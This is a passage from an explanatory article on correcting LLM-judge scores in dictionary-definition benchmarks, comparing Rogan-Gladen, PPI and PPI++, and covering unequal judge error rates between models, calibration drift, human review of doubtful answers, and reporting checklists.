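For the weak model, this means about nine wrong answers for each right one, and for the strong model, about eight right answers for each wrong one. A random sample of each model's own answers would have 19 wrong answers for each right one from the weak model, and nine right answers for each wrong one from the strong model. These ratios are close enough that special sampling isn't worth much effort. But a random sample from the weak model contains too few right answers to measure the false-failure rate, which is needed to correct the strong model's score.

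The paper's interval also allows for samples without errors by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group. If all 50 verdicts in a group are correct, it uses an error rate of 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method corrects the score without calculating $m$ and $f$. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. People grade a random sample of the test answers, and the researcher adds the difference between their pass rate and the judge's to the judge's overall score:

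$$\hat p = q + (h - j)$$

Here $h$ is the share of the sample that people pass and $j$ is the share that the judge passes.

Suppose the judge passes 60 percent of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 100, it passes 62 and people pass 57. People pass 5 points fewer than the judge, so the corrected accuracy is 60 − 5 = 55 percent. This is lower than people's 57 percent because the sample seems slightly easier than the full test, since the judge passed 62 percent of the sample and 60 percent overall.

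A difference of −5 could come from 5 false passes, or from 12 false passes and 7 false failures. The estimate is 55 percent either way, but the interval is about ±5 points if the judge made 5 errors and ±9 points if it made 19. The human grades alone would give 57 percent, ±10 points. Using the judge can therefore halve the uncertainty if it is accurate, but barely reduces it if the judge makes 19 errors in 100.

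A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(q - j)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the human result alone. The researcher estimates the value of $\lambda$ that gives the narrowest interval, so a poor judge gets little weight.

### Choosing between the two corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method does better than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$.

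They also tried the methods on human votes about which of two chatbot replies was better, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90 percent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly the whole scale. The judges were weak, with $1-m-f$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

The difference is much smaller for a good judge. The next table shows the approximate 95 percent margin, in percentage points, for the judge with 5 and 3 percent errors. The margins come from the published variance formulas and assume that the judge grades 1,851 answers and people grade a random 200.

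| True accuracy | 200 human grades alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.0 | ±2.9 | ±2.7 | ±2.1 |
| 50% | ±6.9 | ±3.8 | ±3.6 | ±3.4 |
| 90% | ±4.2 | ±3.7 | ±3.4 | ±2.7 |

Even a judge this accurate adds little when grading a very weak model. It helps most with models that score near the middle of the scale, where the human sample alone is least precise.

But PPI needs a calibration sample with the same share of right answers as the test. Suppose researchers calibrate the same judge on a set that is half right and half wrong. People pass 50 percent of it and the judge passes 49 percent, so PPI adds one point to every score. If the judge scored a model at 7.6 percent when its true accuracy was 5 percent, PPI would raise the score to 8.6. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5, because $m$ and $f$ don't depend on the share of right answers.

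*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same in simulations, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed it by comparing Rogan-Gladen with its own method, which learns from the calibration sample how to convert judge scores into human ones. When the mix changed, the learned conversion was wrong by up to 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7. The learned conversion was more efficient when the samples matched.

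So PPI++ is the better choice when people can grade a random sample of each tested model's answers. Rogan-Gladen suits a calibration set with a different mix of right and wrong answers, such as one balanced on purpose, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in that set and in the test data. A sample drawn separately from the judge's passes and failures, as in Mainz, needs neither method, because scaling each group up to its full size already gives a corrected accuracy.

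### Comparing models

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, its errors shrink the gap between their scores without changing their order. For example, if it rejects 5 percent of correct explanations and accepts 3 percent of incorrect ones, true accuracies of 60 and 65 percent appear as 58.2 and 62.8 percent.

Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge fails 5 percent of right answers from both models, but passes 10 percent of model A's wrong answers and only 3 percent of model B's. This could happen if A's mistakes are closer to the dictionary. If A is right 60 percent of the time and B 62 percent, A scores 61 percent and B about 60 percent.

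Correcting both scores with the average false-pass rate of 6.5 percent increases A's false lead from one point to 1.1, because the formula divides the lead by 0.885. Only separate error rates for each model restore the right order, and measuring them takes a lot of grading. With 100 wrong answers from each model, a standard test would detect the difference between false-pass rates of 10 and 3 percent only about half the time.

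Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A shared Rogan-Gladen correction increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval still excluded the true difference.

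For Gemma's answers, that judge's $1-m-f$ was only 0.09, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge with a dictionary entry should do far better. But Fiedler also found a false gap in mathematics, where the judges were better and their measured quality didn't differ clearly between the two models. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. So when two models are nearly tied, a test that finds no difference in the judge's error rates is not enough to justify using the same rates for both.

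High agreement with people doesn't rule out a false gap either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a significant difference between equally good groups about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. In another simulated example, a new version produced shorter texts and was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but a judge that favored long texts scored it 0.08 points lower than the old version. After a correction using 15 human-graded texts per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead.

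If neither of the judge's error rates differs by more than $d$ points between two models, the difference can create a false gap of at most $d$ points in their scores. No plausible difference in a good judge's error rates could produce a 20-point lead. The top two models in Mainz were only 0.8 points apart, so a difference of less than one point in false-pass rates could have put them in the wrong order.

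When models' scores are closer, people should grade every model's answers to the same words. Researchers can then apply PPI to the difference between the models on each word, which removes some of the variation between easy and hard words. If they calculate a confidence interval by resampling, they should resample words, keeping all the models' answers to each word together.

### When a calibration stops holding

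Calibration results apply to the kind of answers that people graded. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a German legal benchmark, shows how a change of writer can matter, although its long case solutions are much harder to grade than definitions. People wrote 15 of the 45 graded solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Three human reviewers graded each solution without knowing who wrote it. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the same solutions and saw a reference solution.

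The judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' at 0.76 on human-written solutions but only 0.64 on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. They used the task creator's grade as the standard and calculated the share of reviewers whose grades were no closer to it than the judge's. That share was 60 percent for human-written solutions and zero for model-written ones. All six judges they tried did worse on model-written solutions.

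With only five reviewers, each one accounts for 20 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval for the 60 percent figure runs from 15 to 95 percent. The drop is therefore a warning, but its size is imprecise. The judge's average score would not have revealed the drop. Across all 45 solutions, that average was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, even though the judge and the reviewers differed by 10.8 points on a typical solution.

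Definitions by native speakers, like those in the Chinese study, can therefore help test an answer key but can't replace calibration on models' answers. Other changes also make old results unreliable, but not all require new human grades.

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model or version | Run the new judge on the answers that people have already graded |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Do the same, with answers that nobody used to choose the wording |
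| Rule for a match | Have people grade again under the new rule |
| Tested model | Have people grade a sample of the new model's answers |
| Instructions to the tested models | Have people grade a sample of the new answers |
| Dictionary or language | Have people grade a new sample and audit the new entries |

The first row matters for any judge hosted on a company's servers, because the company can change the model behind a name. It takes little work to keep the hand-graded answers and rerun the judge on them before each new round of tests. If the verdicts have changed, the researcher can recalculate the correction using the old human grades.

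### When the judge isn't worth calibrating

Researchers who can have people grade a calibration sample could instead use those grades directly and drop the judge. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two options for eight models that graded one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading.

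This result is less discouraging for dictionary tests than it looks, because the judges had no answer key and the comparison used the Rogan-Gladen correction, which needs a good judge. If a judge's two error rates are equal and above about 15 percent, that method cannot beat direct grading at any accuracy. The fire-safety judge had a reference, and its error rates were 15 and 3 percent. By Choi and colleagues' formula, direct grading would need about 1.4 times as many labels as calibrating that judge.

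Judges that are given a reference can also agree well with people. In the question-answering study by Han and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge from Mainz, had an average kappa of 0.786 with the three human graders, compared with 0.801 among the graders themselves.

For PPI++, Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge adds. If people grade $k$ of $N$ answers and the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's is $\rho$, the result is about as precise as

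$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1-\rho^2\,(1-k/N)}$$

human grades alone. In Arawjo's simulations, the judge was worth having from a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each human grade count for roughly one and a half. Below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, it added almost nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of how well LLM ratings match those of workers, had a $\rho^2$ of at most 0.085, and the judge's help could narrow the uncertainty by no more than about 4 percent.

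The Chinese study's judge would easily meet this threshold. If its kappa of 0.74 is right and the judge and graders passed similar shares of answers, $\rho^2$ is about 0.55. Combining the 1,000 human grades with the judge's verdicts on all 85,662 answers would then estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 2,200 human grades alone. However, each of the 18 models had only about 56 human grades.

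In Choi and colleagues' six favorable pairings, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from 9 cents to over 21 dollars. A small test may not need a judge, since one person spending 15 seconds on each answer could grade all 1,851 answers from one Mainz model in under eight hours.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

People can take over grading the answers that the judge is most likely to get wrong, as a middle option between grading every answer and grading only a sample. Good candidates are answers on which two judges disagree, answers whose verdict changes when the definitions are reordered, and answers that the judge failed even though they repeat most of the reference.

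These answers can't double as the calibration sample, because the judge's error rate on them will be unusually high. It's better to treat them as a separate group and combine the results by size. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are doubtful, and people accept 45 percent of them. The judge passes 70 percent of the other 9,000, and a random sample from those shows that its pass rate is 2 points too high. The overall accuracy is then

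$$0.1 \times 45\% + 0.9 \times 68\% = 65.7\%$$

The random sample from the other 9,000 is essential, because two judges may agree on the same wrong verdict.

### Deciding what the verdicts can be used for

The amount of checking depends on what the researchers want to do with the verdicts.

| Use | Errors that matter most | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that models know very few words | False failures | A large sample of failures |
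| Ranking models that are far apart | Error rates that differ between models | Samples from a weak and a strong model |
| Ranking models that are close together | The same, even if the difference is small | Human grades for the same words from each model |
| Publishing an accuracy figure | Both kinds, unless they cancel | A random sample and a correction |
| Listing the words a model doesn't know | False failures | A person reads each failure |
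| Accepting definitions for a dictionary | False passes | A person reads each pass |

No correction helps with the last two uses, because they depend on individual verdicts. The judge can still save work by sorting the answers, but a person has to confirm the verdicts that matter.

For the other uses, the decision can go in this order:

1. If people can grade all the answers in the time available, they should do that and skip the judge.
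2. Otherwise, finish the match rule and the judge's prompt on practice answers, then draw a random sample of each model's answers for people to grade. Arawjo recommends at least 30 grades per model and gives no results below 15. For a model that knows 5 percent of the words, 30 answers would include only one or two right ones, so 200 is a more sensible number.
3. Calculate the judge's error rates and its correlation with people. If $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, report the human grades alone, or improve the judge and test it on new answers.
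4. If the judge is good enough, correct every score, including those with high agreement. Use separate samples for models that are close together.
5. If the corrected interval is too wide for the intended claim, have people grade more answers or make a weaker claim. Choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable number would defeat the purpose.

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists. Adapted to a dictionary test, a complete report includes:

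- the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, and the rule for a match;
- the source of the references and the results of the audit;
- how the researchers drew the calibration sample, who graded it and how often the graders agreed before settling their differences;
- the counts of right passes, false passes, false failures and right failures, separately for each tested model, so that other researchers can apply a different correction;
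- the raw score and the corrected score, with the name of the correction;
- a confidence interval, and whether it includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample as well as from the choice of words;
- whether any models share a calibration, and the evidence that their error rates are similar;
- how many answers people regraded, and how the researchers chose them.
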